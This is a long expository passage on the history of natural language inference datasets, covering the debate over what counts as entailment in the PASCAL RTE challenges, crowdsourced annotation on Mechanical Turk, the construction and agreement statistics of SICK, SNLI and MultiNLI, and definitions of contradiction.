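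Zaenen and colleagues count presuppositions as conventional implicatures, and these survive negation. Someone who writes "Kerry realized that Bush was right" is committed to Bush having been right, and so is someone who writes "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right." Journalists often supply background in this way. A report that Hanssen, "who sold FBI secrets to the Russians," could face the death penalty is about the penalty, but readers also learn from it that he sold secrets. A small change in wording can remove the commitment. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the writer to Ames's success, while "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not.

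*Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, a later paper by Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen of the same group, discusses an example of conversational implicature. Most readers of "Ed was able to open the door" will infer that Ed opened it, but the writer can add "but he kept it closed" without contradiction.

Two tests separate the three kinds. One is to negate the premise, and the other is to see whether the author can withdraw the inference:

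| Kind of inference | Premise | Inference | If the premise is negated | Can the author withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Bill murdered John. | Bill killed John. | it no longer follows | no |
| Conventional implicature | Kerry realized that Bush was right. | Bush was right. | it still follows | no |
| Conversational implicature | Ed was able to open the door. | Ed opened the door. | the opposite follows | yes |

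The result of the negation test depends on the verb and the grammar around it. "Ed forgot to close the door" entails that he didn't close it, and "Ed did not forget to close the door" entails that he did. But "Ed forgot that the door was closed" and "Ed did not forget that the door was closed" both entail that it was closed. Nairn and colleagues could not find this information in any public dictionary for computers, so they compiled their own. At the time, they had classified 400 of about 1,250 relevant verbs, and roughly a third of the 400 carried some implication of this sort.

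Zaenen and colleagues would allow all three kinds in a test like PASCAL's. They admit that a conversational implicature could be wrong. But because PASCAL's texts come without context, they think it reasonable to accept the usual implicatures unless the sentence itself cancels them. They exclude implicatures that depend on a particular situation. For example, a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's handwriting suggests that the candidate is not very bright, but only to a reader who knows that it is a letter of recommendation.

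They also allowed some knowledge of the world. Almost everything people write depends on a shared calendar, shared units of measurement and basic geometry, and they saw no point in excluding stable, widely known facts such as Baghdad being in Iraq. They wanted test makers to define this knowledge more explicitly, but they gave only examples of it themselves. This is the weakest part of their proposal, since most disputed labels depend on background knowledge.

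### The labels they objected to

Zaenen and colleagues went through pairs from the RTE-1 development set and found several that they thought did not belong there. The texts below are slightly adapted:

| Text | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer who had contact with cows suffering from BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease," has died of what seems to be the human form. | Bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for the "mad cow disease." | true |
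| Nirvana leader Kurt Cobain hopes he won't become so blissful that he is boring, a remark that explains the coda of his "Teen Spirit." | "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. | false |
| It is becoming more difficult to obtain green cards. | Green card is now difficult to receive. | true |
| A statement said to be from al Qaida claims that the group has kidnapped an American in Riyadh and killed a second one. | A U.S. citizen working in Riyadh has been kidnapped. | true |
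| Before September 11, 2001, the White House failed to act on the domestic threat from al Qaida. | White House ignored the threat of attack. | true |

Zaenen and colleagues argue that readers of the text about the farmer have to know that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a disease, because BSE can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. They ask why annotators may use that knowledge but not the knowledge that people often shorten the title of Nirvana's song to "Teen Spirit."

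Under RTE-1's definition, the label for mad cow disease is defensible. The initials match, "bovine" refers to cattle, and the text equates BSE with mad cow disease, so even a reader who had never seen the full name could probably work it out. But similar reasoning applies to "Teen Spirit." The text mentions Nirvana's leader and the coda, or closing passage, of something of his with that name, so the hypothesis is very probably true. The objection holds because the definition gives no reason to treat the two pairs differently, and the label for "Teen Spirit" is probably the wrong one.

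The objection about green cards is weaker. Zaenen and colleagues call the label a plain error because something can become more difficult and still be easy. That is logically correct, but RTE-1 accepted inferences that were very probable without being certain. Writers seldom report that an easy thing has become slightly less easy, so most readers will conclude that green cards are now hard to get. The author could add "but they're still easy to get" without contradiction, so the inference resembles a conversational implicature, which Zaenen and colleagues would allow. At worst, this is one of the vague cases that annotators were supposed to avoid.

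The al Qaida label is hard to defend. A reader can assume that the journalist is honest without trusting everyone the journalist quotes, and Zaenen and colleagues add that the word "claimed" may signal doubt. Even if a typical reader in 2004 would have believed the kidnapping had probably happened, the label breaks RTE-1's rule that every part of the hypothesis must follow from the text, because the text doesn't mention that the victim was *working* in Riyadh.

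The objection to the White House pair also holds, though less clearly. In *Word Play*, Karttunen (2007) puts "fail to" in a class of verbs that settle whether something happened. If Bill failed to solve a problem, he didn't solve it. So the text entails that the White House did not act. But ignoring a threat means paying no attention to it, and officials could have studied this one for months without acting. A reader who takes "ignored" loosely, as "did nothing about," will accept the label. This appears to be the same pair in which MITRE's researchers questioned the step from a domestic threat to a threat of attack.

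Zaenen and colleagues blamed the White House label on the way annotators found the pairs. Two journalists described the same inaction with different slants, so the two sentences share an entailment (the White House did not act) but neither entails the other. The researchers proposed dropping the requirement that both sentences come from real texts, and adding invented pairs that test each kind of inference. They expected people to call this artificial, and replied that separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world is artificial anyway, and that researchers have to divide the problem into manageable parts.

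Their explanation describes only the RTE-1 setting in which annotators matched sentences from different reports of the same story. In most of the other settings, annotators already wrote the hypotheses themselves.

### Manning's reply and the rejoinder

Christopher Manning, a computer scientist and linguist at Stanford, replied in 2006 with a paper whose title includes the phrase "you know it when you see it." According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's summary in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Manning opposed rules that prescribe which inferences people may draw in a given context. He argued that annotation should be natural for people without training, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures.

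In the talk *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) described the aim as drawing conclusions "as a human would," with whatever common sense is necessary. In his example, Romano Prodi met George Bush last week to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A program should conclude that Bush has met Prodi and that there are farming subsidies in the US, but not that Bush abolished farming subsidies in Europe. A linguist would call the meeting an entailment and say that the writer takes the existence of the subsidies for granted. Ordinary readers draw both conclusions, and avoid the mistake about Bush, without knowing this distinction.

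This position has a lot of merit, because the people who use search engines and question-answering systems are ordinary readers who want to know what a text conveys. Nairn and colleagues mention a professor who, when a student asks "Did you have the time to read my paper?", answers yes without having read it. The answer may be literally true, but it is very misleading. A program that did not conclude that the professor had read the paper would make no logical error, but it would miss what the student understood.

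The linguists' categories are also hard to apply, even for linguists. Nairn and colleagues relied on agreement among several annotators, who searched the web for examples of each verb, but still found it difficult in some cases to tell an entailment from a conversational implicature. Instructions based on these distinctions could therefore confuse untrained annotators more than guide them. Annotators who learn the rules may also report what the rules predict instead of what they understood.

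"You know it when you see it" works as a standard only if people's judgments agree, and the RTE-1 judges disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs. A label based on natural judgment also doesn't show why the annotators chose it. When a program gets the green card pair wrong, its developers can't tell whether it lacks knowledge of immigration, has missed an implicature or has applied a stricter standard than the annotators did.

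Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied to Manning in "Circumscribing is not excluding." Their 2005 proposal had already accepted implicatures and some knowledge of the world, so Manning's case for including these did not count against it. They wanted test makers to know, and state, what kind of inference each item requires.

Their group's other work suggests how to do this without discarding anything. When Nairn and colleagues classified verbs, they flagged conversational implicatures for later attention. For example, a reader may take "Ed did not refuse to participate" to mean that he participated, but the writer could add that he wasn't eligible. They therefore recorded no entailment for "did not refuse." They also preferred a test with three answers, true, false and unknown, to PASCAL's early format, which combined false and unknown. A year later the group entered RTE-3. *Precision-focused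 Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes two versions of their system, one that detected entailment and contradiction strictly and one that did so more loosely.

The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Both preferred the term "inference" to "entailment," and researchers can collect natural judgments first and have specialists classify them afterwards. They disagreed mainly about whether the categories should shape the test from the start. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski think the field has since moved in Manning's direction.

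The PASCAL organizers partly met the demand for explicitness. The RTE-2 guidelines, which Poliak reprints, list some facts that annotators may take for granted, such as that a company has a CEO and that a CEO is an employee. But the list ends in "etc.," so it would not have helped anyone decide the Nirvana example.

### Recording the steps behind a label

Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010), in *Ask not what Textual Entailment can do for You*, argued that a single unexplained label per pair is not enough for people who build systems, because a program usually has to get several things right at once. If it identifies what a pronoun refers to but fails on a calculation, its answer is still wrong, and its score doesn't reflect the better handling of pronouns.

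Their example pairs a text about "the purchase of LexCorp by BMI" for $2 billion with the hypothesis "BMI acquired another company." A reader has to recognize that LexCorp is a company, turn the noun "purchase" into a verb, make BMI its subject, and know that whoever purchases something acquires it. If the hypothesis is instead "BMI bought LexCorp for $3.4Bn," the reader takes most of the same steps but then notices that the prices differ. The two sentences contradict each other if they are about the same sale.

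Two annotators marked the steps needed for 210 pairs from RTE-5. They judged that 35 percent of the pairs required working out that two expressions refer to the same thing, 33 percent a simple rewriting rule, and 25 percent a relation between word meanings. The annotation also showed that one of the best systems in RTE-5 was wrong on all ten pairs that required reasoning about numbers, a weakness that its overall score did not show.

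Agreement between the annotators varied widely by type of inference step, from a kappa of 0.85 for reasoning about numbers to 0.41 for "factoid," a category applied to 15 percent of the pairs. If this category covers isolated facts about the world, as its name suggests, then the annotators agreed least on what Zaenen and colleagues had left undefined.

Sammons and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict each pair's label from the steps that the annotators had marked. Its accuracy rose from 75 to 97 percent when the researchers added a group of features, such as a mismatch between names, that the annotators had marked only on pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow. Because those features practically contain the answer, the higher figure doesn't show that the steps explain the labels almost completely.

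### Adding the missing premises

Sammons and colleagues recorded the steps a program must take, which don't show whether the text is sufficient for the conclusion. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020) tested sufficiency directly in *Improving the precision of natural textual entailment problem datasets*. They took 150 random pairs from the RTE-3 development set, all of which the organizers had labelled as entailments, and had three experts in logic or linguistics judge each one again. They told the experts to look for missing premises and write down any they found.

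In about half of the 449 judgments they collected, the expert accepted the entailment as it stood. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis then reviewed the answers and settled on a verdict for each pair:

| Verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes, as it stands | 44 |
| Yes, with one or more added premises | 64 |
| No | 42 |

By their standard, fewer than a third of the official entailments follow from the text alone. The most common reason for a "no" was that the original annotators had treated a claim as a fact, as in the al Qaida pair. This happened in 12 of the 42 pairs. One text reports a warning by the British Medical Association that mental health problems are increasing among children and adolescents, and the hypothesis states that they are increasing. In eight other pairs, the annotators had confused an intention or a possibility with an event, for example by assuming that a footballer who "was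 allowed to leave" Milan in 1987 did leave.

These figures are not an error rate for RTE-3, because the experts applied a much stricter standard than the original annotators and were looking for gaps. Their panel even objected to inferring that an atomic bomb "was dropped" on Hiroshima from a text saying that it "was exploded on Hiroshima", since a bomb can explode without being dropped. A typical reader would accept this inference, and probably the one about mental health, but might reject the al Qaida pair, because how probable a reported claim seems depends on how much the reader trusts the source.

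The experts also disagreed about what counts as a gap. One text describes Philip Morris as the company "that makes Marlboro," and the hypothesis is that it owns the brand. All three experts noticed that a company can make a product without owning the brand. Two answered "yes, if" making Marlboro involves owning the brand, and one answered "no, because" it doesn't. Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 for yes against no. It rose to 0.33 when Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis instead compared the unqualified yeses with all the other answers. This is well below the 0.6 of the RTE-1 judges, though they considered it a sign of good reliability.

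The method does avoid one problem in the debate, which is how to separate knowledge of words from knowledge of the world. Zaenen and colleagues treated the step from murder to killing as knowledge of language, but Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis point out that the exact relation between the two words may not be obvious to someone with little legal background. They stopped trying to make the distinction and had the experts list whatever they relied on, so annotators no longer have to guess which facts to ignore. FraCaS had done much the same by adding a premise about Swedes being Scandinavian. But the method is slow, and collecting the judgments on 150 pairs took nearly six months.

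### What a reader is justified in inferring

Korman and colleagues, working in philosophy and information science, made a separate attempt to settle the dispute. They agreed with the PASCAL organizers that entailment should be defined in terms of readers rather than logic, but they found counterexamples to the usual wording about what a reader would typically infer.

Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now," but that conclusion comes from the act of reading and not from what the sentence means. The definition should therefore require an inference from the proposition that the text expresses. Another text reports that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath. It seems to entail that he doesn't have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, yet hardly any reader would think of that. So Korman and colleagues replaced what readers *would* infer with what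 they would be *justified* in inferring. (Annotators see the hypothesis as well as the text, so in practice this problem seldom arises.)

They also removed the reference to probability. If John bought one ticket in a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but they argue that the text leaves open who won, so a reader is justified in inferring only that John *probably* lost. This departs from the PASCAL guidelines, under which an annotator could reasonably label the pair true. It also depends on an intuition that not everyone shares, as philosophers have long disagreed about what it is rational to believe in lottery cases.

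In their final definition, a text entails a hypothesis for a group of readers if members of that group would typically be justified in inferring the hypothesis on reading the text. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, who know the city, but not for most other people. A text about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate can entail a hypothesis about FeSO₄·7H₂O only for chemists. Dataset makers can therefore answer the question about BSE and "Teen Spirit" by deciding who the readers are and what they know.

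The definition takes something from each side of the earlier dispute. Like Manning, Korman and colleagues accept implicatures and ordinary background knowledge. But they also require an inference to be justified, so most readers can be wrong, as Zaenen and colleagues thought the annotators were about al Qaida. Counting what annotators infer therefore can't fully determine the correct label. Someone has to judge whether their inferences are justified, and competent people may disagree about that too, as MITRE's judges did about whether an airport that operates safely also operates smoothly.

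## How crowd workers came to write and label the pairs

While linguists and the PASCAL organizers argued over which inferences annotators should accept, other researchers asked whether the annotators had to be specialists. On Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website, anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers a few cents to do them. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) used it to collect answers for five language tasks, including RTE-1, that experts had already labelled.

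### Ten votes for a cent

Snow and colleagues kept their instructions short and gave examples of each answer. A worker saw two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. For instance, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump," but not from a sentence about a government plan to raise oil prices. Ten workers judged each of the 800 test pairs. The 8,000 labels arrived within four days and cost $8, or a tenth of a cent each.

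The researchers then took the majority answer for each pair and settled ties at random. Voting can produce a reliable answer from unreliable workers if they make different mistakes. If each worker is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of nine is right about 90 percent of the time. A tenth vote doesn't improve accuracy, because it can only confirm the majority or create a tie. But if most workers misread a pair in the same way, or apply a different standard from the experts, adding votes won't correct the error.

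Agreement with the official labels rose as Snow and colleagues added votes, reaching 89.7 percent with all ten. They compared this with the MITRE and Microsoft checks of RTE-1, which had found agreement of 91 and 96 percent. A better comparison is the 95 percent that two specialists, Bos and Markert, reached on the whole test set, about five points above the ten workers' combined result. Snow and colleagues' estimate that four non-experts are worth one expert comes from another of their tasks, rating the emotions in news headlines.

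RTE-1 was also a favourable test, because the organizers had already removed the disputed pairs. The experiment therefore shows that a crowd can mostly reproduce expert labels on pairs people tend to agree about, but not how the crowd would have labelled the disputed ones.

The workers varied a lot in quality. Many did only the minimum of 20 pairs, a small number did much of the work, and a few gave answers that were mostly noise. Snow and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting the votes, using pairs with known expert labels to estimate how each worker tends to answer. For a new pair, they calculated

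$$\log \frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_{w} \log \frac{P(y_w \mid \text{true})}{P(y_w \mid \text{false})} + \log \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer of worker $w$. The last term is zero if true and false pairs are equally common. A worker who answers at random has no influence, because the two probabilities in the sum are equal and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The formula also handles bias. Suppose a worker accepts 90 percent of the true pairs but also 45 percent of the false ones. A "true" from this worker favours the label true by only 2 to 1, while a "false" favours the label false by 5.5 to 1, since someone so easily persuaded seldom rejects a true pair.

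Weighting the votes raised agreement with the official labels by four percentage points on average. Some of the gain may have come from discounting careless workers, and some from correcting careful ones who were stricter or more lenient than the experts. The formula treats both problems the same way. It also assumes that every pair has one true label, although a careful reader could defend either answer for pairs like the one about green cards.

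In another of the five tasks, workers had to say what kind of president a passage was about. In one passage, the experts had wrongly labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against that label.

The price attracted as much attention as the accuracy. *Creating Speech and Language Data with Amazon Mechanical Turk*, an overview of such work, calls the number of labels "staggering": over 21,000 across the five tasks for just over $25. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), a later analysis of the RTE labels, is less favourable, reporting low agreement between individual workers. This is unsurprising for a task whose boundaries are partly subjective, and a majority vote can match the experts well even when the workers disagree a lot.

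Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, objected that boasting about the low cost ignored the ethics of using the site for labour. At a tenth of a cent per label, a worker who judged a pair every ten seconds would have earned 36 cents an hour.

### Asking the crowd to write

Crowd workers could label existing pairs, but new pairs still came from experts, who produced them slowly. Negri, Bentivogli and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Divide and Conquer* that in the first five PASCAL challenges, every 1,000 pairs on which three annotators agreed took about two and a half person-months. The next step was to have the crowd write the hypotheses too.

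In *Cheap Facts and Counter-Facts*, Wang and Callison-Burch (2010) took texts from RTE-5, highlighted a name in each and asked workers to write either facts about it or statements that contradicted the text. Workers could add common knowledge, such as Paris being in France, but were supposed to rely mainly on the text. For contradictions, they were to avoid words like "not" and "never." In one text, a friend found Bill McInerney dead in his living room, and a worker wrote "Bill McInerney is still alive." Each sentence cost about one cent, and collecting them all took a few hours.

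The workers found contradictions much harder to write than facts. After removing invalid and copied sentences, Wang and Callison-Burch had 790 facts but only 203 contradictions. For a text about flooding in Yemen, workers supplied several facts and no usable contradiction. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged 76 percent of the facts and 84 percent of the contradictions valid, so the workers' sentences needed checking before anyone could rely on them.

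Negri and colleagues thought entailment was too hard to explain to untrained people, so they designed tasks that didn't require explaining it. One worker rewrote a sentence without changing its meaning, or added or removed information. Other workers then decided whether the two versions contained the same information and, if not, which contained more. If one sentence says everything that another does and adds something, it entails the other, so the researchers could work out the direction of entailment from these answers. They mixed in test questions to catch careless workers, and kept an annotation only if four out of five people agreed. The method produced more than 1,600 pairs, but it couldn't produce contradictions, because workers were only supposed to paraphrase the original sentence, add information to it or remove information from it.

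Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, used rules to write the sentence pairs and crowd workers only to label them. Their dataset, SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), has about 10,000 pairs. It was meant for programs that build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words, so Marelli and colleagues took plain sentences, without names or idioms, from captions of photos and videos. They altered these sentences using rules, some of which preserve the meaning, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Other rules reverse the meaning by adding a negation or replacing a word with its opposite, and others rearrange the words into a sentence that means something else. Crowd workers then labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

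SICK was several times larger than any of the PASCAL sets, but Bowman and colleagues, who published SNLI a year later, still found its 4,500 training pairs too few. They also noted that its partly automatic construction had left spurious patterns in the data. The labels were unbalanced because they depended on which pairs the rules produced. If the labels are reduced to entailment and non-entailment, a program that always answered "non-entailment" would be right on 71 percent of the SICK test pairs.

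### A caption without its photo

For SNLI, a worker on Mechanical Turk saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three alternative captions: one that is "definitely" a true description of the photo, one that "might be" true, and one that is "definitely" false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. The instructions never mention entailment or inference, and they explain the task mostly through an example about dogs in a field.

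Workers were to use only the caption "and what you know about the world." The instructions set no limit on this knowledge and, unlike the RTE-2 guidelines, gave no list of permitted facts. Bowman and colleagues left out the photos so that anyone could recover the label from the two sentences alone. A worker who saw that the dogs were puppies might have called "Some puppies are running" definitely true, although the caption doesn't support it. The imagined photo still gave both sentences a single scene to describe.

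The captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that other crowd workers had written for some 30,000 photos in an earlier project. Those workers hadn't taken the photos, so they described what they could see. A photographer is more likely to write something like "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula," which describes almost nothing in the picture and would be hard to contradict with another caption.

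Below the instructions, the page had a box for each sentence, an optional box for reporting problems, and a link to answers to common questions. Workers did not have to read these answers, which Bowman and colleagues added to as the work went on. The answers included a warning against reusing the same sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done, and advice on length and complexity. The researchers set no minimum length and accepted fragments as well as full sentences. The hypotheses were short, averaging about eight words against fourteen for the captions.

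About 2,500 people took part, and each wrote more than 200 hypotheses on average. The PASCAL organizers had kept only pairs on which their annotators agreed. For each caption in SNLI, workers wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis, so every pair had a label from the start. This also solved the shortage of contradictions that Wang and Callison-Burch had faced.

### Three votes out of five

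A label that only the writer has seen could be a mistake, so Bowman and colleagues had other workers check about a tenth of the corpus (roughly 57,000 pairs). They followed the procedure that had produced the labels for SICK. Four workers read each pair without seeing the writer's label and chose entailment, neutral or contradiction. At first, the researchers admitted anyone with a very good record on previous jobs, but they caught some guessing at random. They deleted the bad work and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. If that group did nearly all of the checking, each member judged about 7,600 pairs on average. The agreement figures therefore reflect the judgments of a small, highly practised group more than those of the 2,500 people who wrote the sentences.

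Each checked pair had five votes, including the writer's own label, and three matching votes decided the gold label. All five votes matched for 58.3 percent of the pairs. The 2 percent without a majority stayed in the published corpus with a dash in place of a gold label. Agreement was lowest for neutral, with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.70 overall.

The 58.3 percent of pairs with a unanimous label are much better evidence than the 98 percent with a majority label that the workers understood the task in a similar way. Five people choosing among three labels at random would still produce a majority for 63 percent of the pairs, but they would be unanimous on only about 1 percent.

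The rule also favours the writer's label, which counts as one of the five votes. That label needs the support of only two of the four checkers, while three of them must choose the same alternative to overrule it. The pair about the woman with the umbrella and the fairy costume kept its neutral label this way, with two checkers for it and two against. The gold label matched the writer's in 91.2 percent of cases and differed in 6.8 percent.

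Some of the disagreement looks like carelessness. For "An older and younger man smiling," a worker wrote the neutral hypothesis "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor." Three of the four checkers agreed, but one chose entailment, although the caption mentions neither cats nor laughter. Bowman and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to "the uncertainty inherent in naturalistic NLI," while describing the overall agreement as extremely high. The sentences were not fully naturalistic, since workers wrote them to order about photos they couldn't see, but the workers did choose their own words, which SICK's rules had not allowed.

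Nobody checked the labels on most of the corpus. The 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs all have five votes each, as do about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs. The other 93 percent of the training pairs have only the label their writer intended. In the checked pairs, the majority failed to confirm the writer's label 8.8 percent of the time. If the unchecked pairs are similar, about 45,000 of them have a label that most readers would not have chosen. The corpus can still be used to compare systems, because the test labels all come from votes and a program with half a million examples can learn despite some errors. The unchecked labels matter more to anyone who treats the training data as a record of what people infer from a sentence, since each one shows only what its writer intended.

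SNLI also lacked two safeguards used in earlier work. Snow and colleagues had used expert labels to weight the votes, and Negri and colleagues had required four votes out of five. In SNLI, all votes count equally, a bare majority is enough, and the published checks compare workers only with each other.

### From captions to ten kinds of English

Captions use a narrow range of language and rarely describe what someone believes, what might happen or what ought to happen. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, also noted that the best programs were already within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, which left little room to tell good systems apart. They repeated the procedure with more varied sentences to build MultiNLI.

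MultiNLI's premises come from ten genres of American English. Two are transcripts of speech, one from telephone calls and the other from face-to-face conversations. The eight written genres are fiction, government documents, fundraising letters, articles from the magazine *Slate*, travel guides, academic books, short pieces on linguistics for general readers, and the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Modal verbs such as "can" and "should" occur in 28 percent of MultiNLI's development pairs and under 1 percent of SNLI's. Negation occurs in 31 percent of MultiNLI's pairs and 5 percent of SNLI's, and verbs of belief such as "know" and "think" occur in 19 percent of MultiNLI's and under 1 percent of SNLI's.

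Williams and colleagues could no longer ask workers for captions, so they wrote five versions of their instructions, for non-fiction, speech, fiction, letters and the September 11 report, each with its own examples and page of common questions. For non-fiction, they told workers to expect a line from an article describing "a situation or event," and asked for one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. As in SNLI, workers were to use the line and what they knew about the world. The researchers tested the wording on workers beforehand and revised it.

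They hired 387 people through another platform, Hybrid. Four of these workers checked each of the 40,000 development and test pairs, but nobody checked the 392,702 training pairs. To encourage care, the researchers labelled 1 percent of the checked pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus whenever a worker gave the same answer. That bonus was a thousand times what Snow and colleagues had paid for a label.

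| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 570,152 | 432,702 |
| Workers | about 2,500 | 387 |
| Average length of premise | 14 words | 22 words |
| Pairs with five votes | about 57,000 | 40,000 |
| All five votes the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual vote matches gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label matches writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label differs from writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
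| No majority | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The agreement figures are almost the same, which surprised the researchers. They had doubted that anyone could write rules clear enough for untrained workers to understand when two sentences refer to the same thing. They had also expected abstract sentences to cause more trouble than captions. They concluded that the workers "agreed on a single task definition" and applied it consistently across genres.

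Another possible explanation is that writers control how difficult their own pairs are. One premise from a travel guide describes a place that has declined and revived countless times over more than 26 centuries, and whose colourful old centre still holds out against "brutal modernity." The worker's entailed sentence is "It has been around for more than 26 centuries." A writer who meets a difficult sentence can pick out the easy part, and the checkers then only have to agree about that part. High agreement on such pairs shows that people understand the instructions in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree about the harder inferences the premises would support.

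Some pairs divided the workers. Given the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian," one worker wrote "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" as a sentence that might be true. One of the four checkers chose entailment, perhaps because lacto-vegetarians do eat dairy products. The gold label is neutral, since the premise doesn't give the speaker's reasons.

### Why the design won

Researchers already knew that more data helped, since the best system in the PASCAL series had used a large corpus of entailment examples. But the challenges provided at most 800 training pairs at a time. That was enough for a program that used a few hand-designed measurements, such as the share of words two sentences have in common, but far too little for neural networks, which start with almost no information about the task and adjust a large number of internal values to fit the examples. By 2015 these networks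 were doing well on simpler language tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and Bowman and colleagues wanted to know whether they could also learn to draw inferences.

They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it, on SICK's 4,500 training pairs alone. It learned to label every one of those pairs correctly but scored only 71.3 percent on the test pairs, so it had largely memorized the examples. When they trained it on SNLI first and then on SICK, its test score rose to 80.8 percent. Annotators agreed with each other on about 84 percent of the pairs, and the best system, which relied on hand-designed features, scored 84.6 percent.

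The same approach failed on RTE-3. With only 800 training pairs, the network couldn't adapt from captions to news, and no version of it gave competitive results. So a large dataset could make up for a small one only if their sentences were fairly similar. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that adding SNLI's captions to the MultiNLI training data made no significant difference to scores on MultiNLI.

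On SNLI's own test pairs, the LSTM reached 77.6 percent and a conventional classifier reached 78.2 percent. The classifier also needed the large corpus. It used individual words and pairs of words as evidence, and without them it scored only 50.4 percent. Both programs were still improving as the researchers added the last of the training data. Two years later, according to Williams and colleagues, a newer network, ESIM, reached 86.7 percent on SNLI but only about 72 percent on MultiNLI.

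The balanced labels also made plain accuracy easy to interpret, because with three equally common answers, a program that always gives the same one scores about 33 percent. Accuracy was harder to interpret in RTE-7, where nearly all the correct answers were "no." The balance took no extra work, since workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, but it is as artificial as the even split in RTE-1.

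The task also suited researchers building general-purpose neural networks. Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, chose it for a competition between programs that turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers representing its meaning. They argued that labelling a pair requires much of what it takes to understand language, but a program only has to choose one of three answers. All five teams beat the organizers' baseline, and the best system reached 74.9 percent. Scores were nearly as high on the five genres missing from the training data, which suggested to Nangia and colleagues that the programs had learned something more general than the patterns of one kind of text.

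Bowman and colleagues made large claims for the task, including that it is an ideal testing ground for theories of meaning. They also openly reported their programs' errors. Every program they tested labelled as entailment the caption "A man wearing padded arm protection is being bitten by a German shepherd dog" paired with the hypothesis "A man bit a dog." A program that counts shared words would have given the same answer for the RTE-1 pair about Latvia and Turkey. The programs also mislabelled "A soup bowl prepares a woman," which someone had written for a caption about a woman preparing soup.

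Another failure, which had less to do with grammar, was that the network trained on SNLI got only 46.7 percent of the SICK test pairs right before its extra training on SICK, even though both datasets use captions and the same three labels. It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected small differences in how the task had been presented to the two groups of workers. If so, "contradiction" did not mean quite the same thing in both datasets.

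## Contradiction, neutrality and whether two sentences describe the same event

In the first three PASCAL challenges, the answer "no" covered both hypotheses that conflict with the text and those the text merely fails to support. The difference matters a lot to an analyst looking for places where two reports disagree, though hardly at all to someone who only wants documents that support a claim. NIST therefore ran an optional pilot alongside RTE-3 in which systems answered yes, no or unknown, much as in FraCaS. The three-way version became a regular option with RTE-4.

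*Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) describes how NIST labelled the 800 test pairs. Two annotators judged each pair independently. NIST kept all 410 official entailments, even where its annotators judged them differently, and its staff settled the annotators' disagreements about the rest. This left 318 pairs labelled unknown and only 72 labelled contradiction.

The two annotators chose the same label for 83 percent of the pairs. If "no" and "unknown" count as one answer, the figure rises to 88 percent, so the third label cost about five points. The published counts also make it possible to work out a kappa for each label and compare it with SNLI:

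| Label | RTE-3 pilot | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Contradiction | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Unknown or neutral | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| All labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Overall agreement is almost the same in RTE-3 and SNLI, but contradiction was much harder to agree on in RTE-3 and was the easiest label in SNLI. One reason is that the RTE-3 organizers had removed pairs on which people disagreed about entailment, but not those on the border between contradiction and unknown. Another is that SNLI's workers wrote their contradictions on request, each about a single photo.

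Systems did far worse than people. In 12 sets of answers from eight organizations, they recognized a contradiction in 101 of 864 cases. They answered "no" 942 times, and in 299 of those cases the text entailed the hypothesis.

### How unlikely a contradiction has to be

In strict logic, two sentences contradict each other if no possible situation makes both true. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) considered this definition too narrow to be useful. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if each sold the other a boat, but most readers would see a conflict. They proposed that two sentences contradict each other when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously." Like the "most likely true" definition of entailment, this relies on likelihood rather than strict logic.

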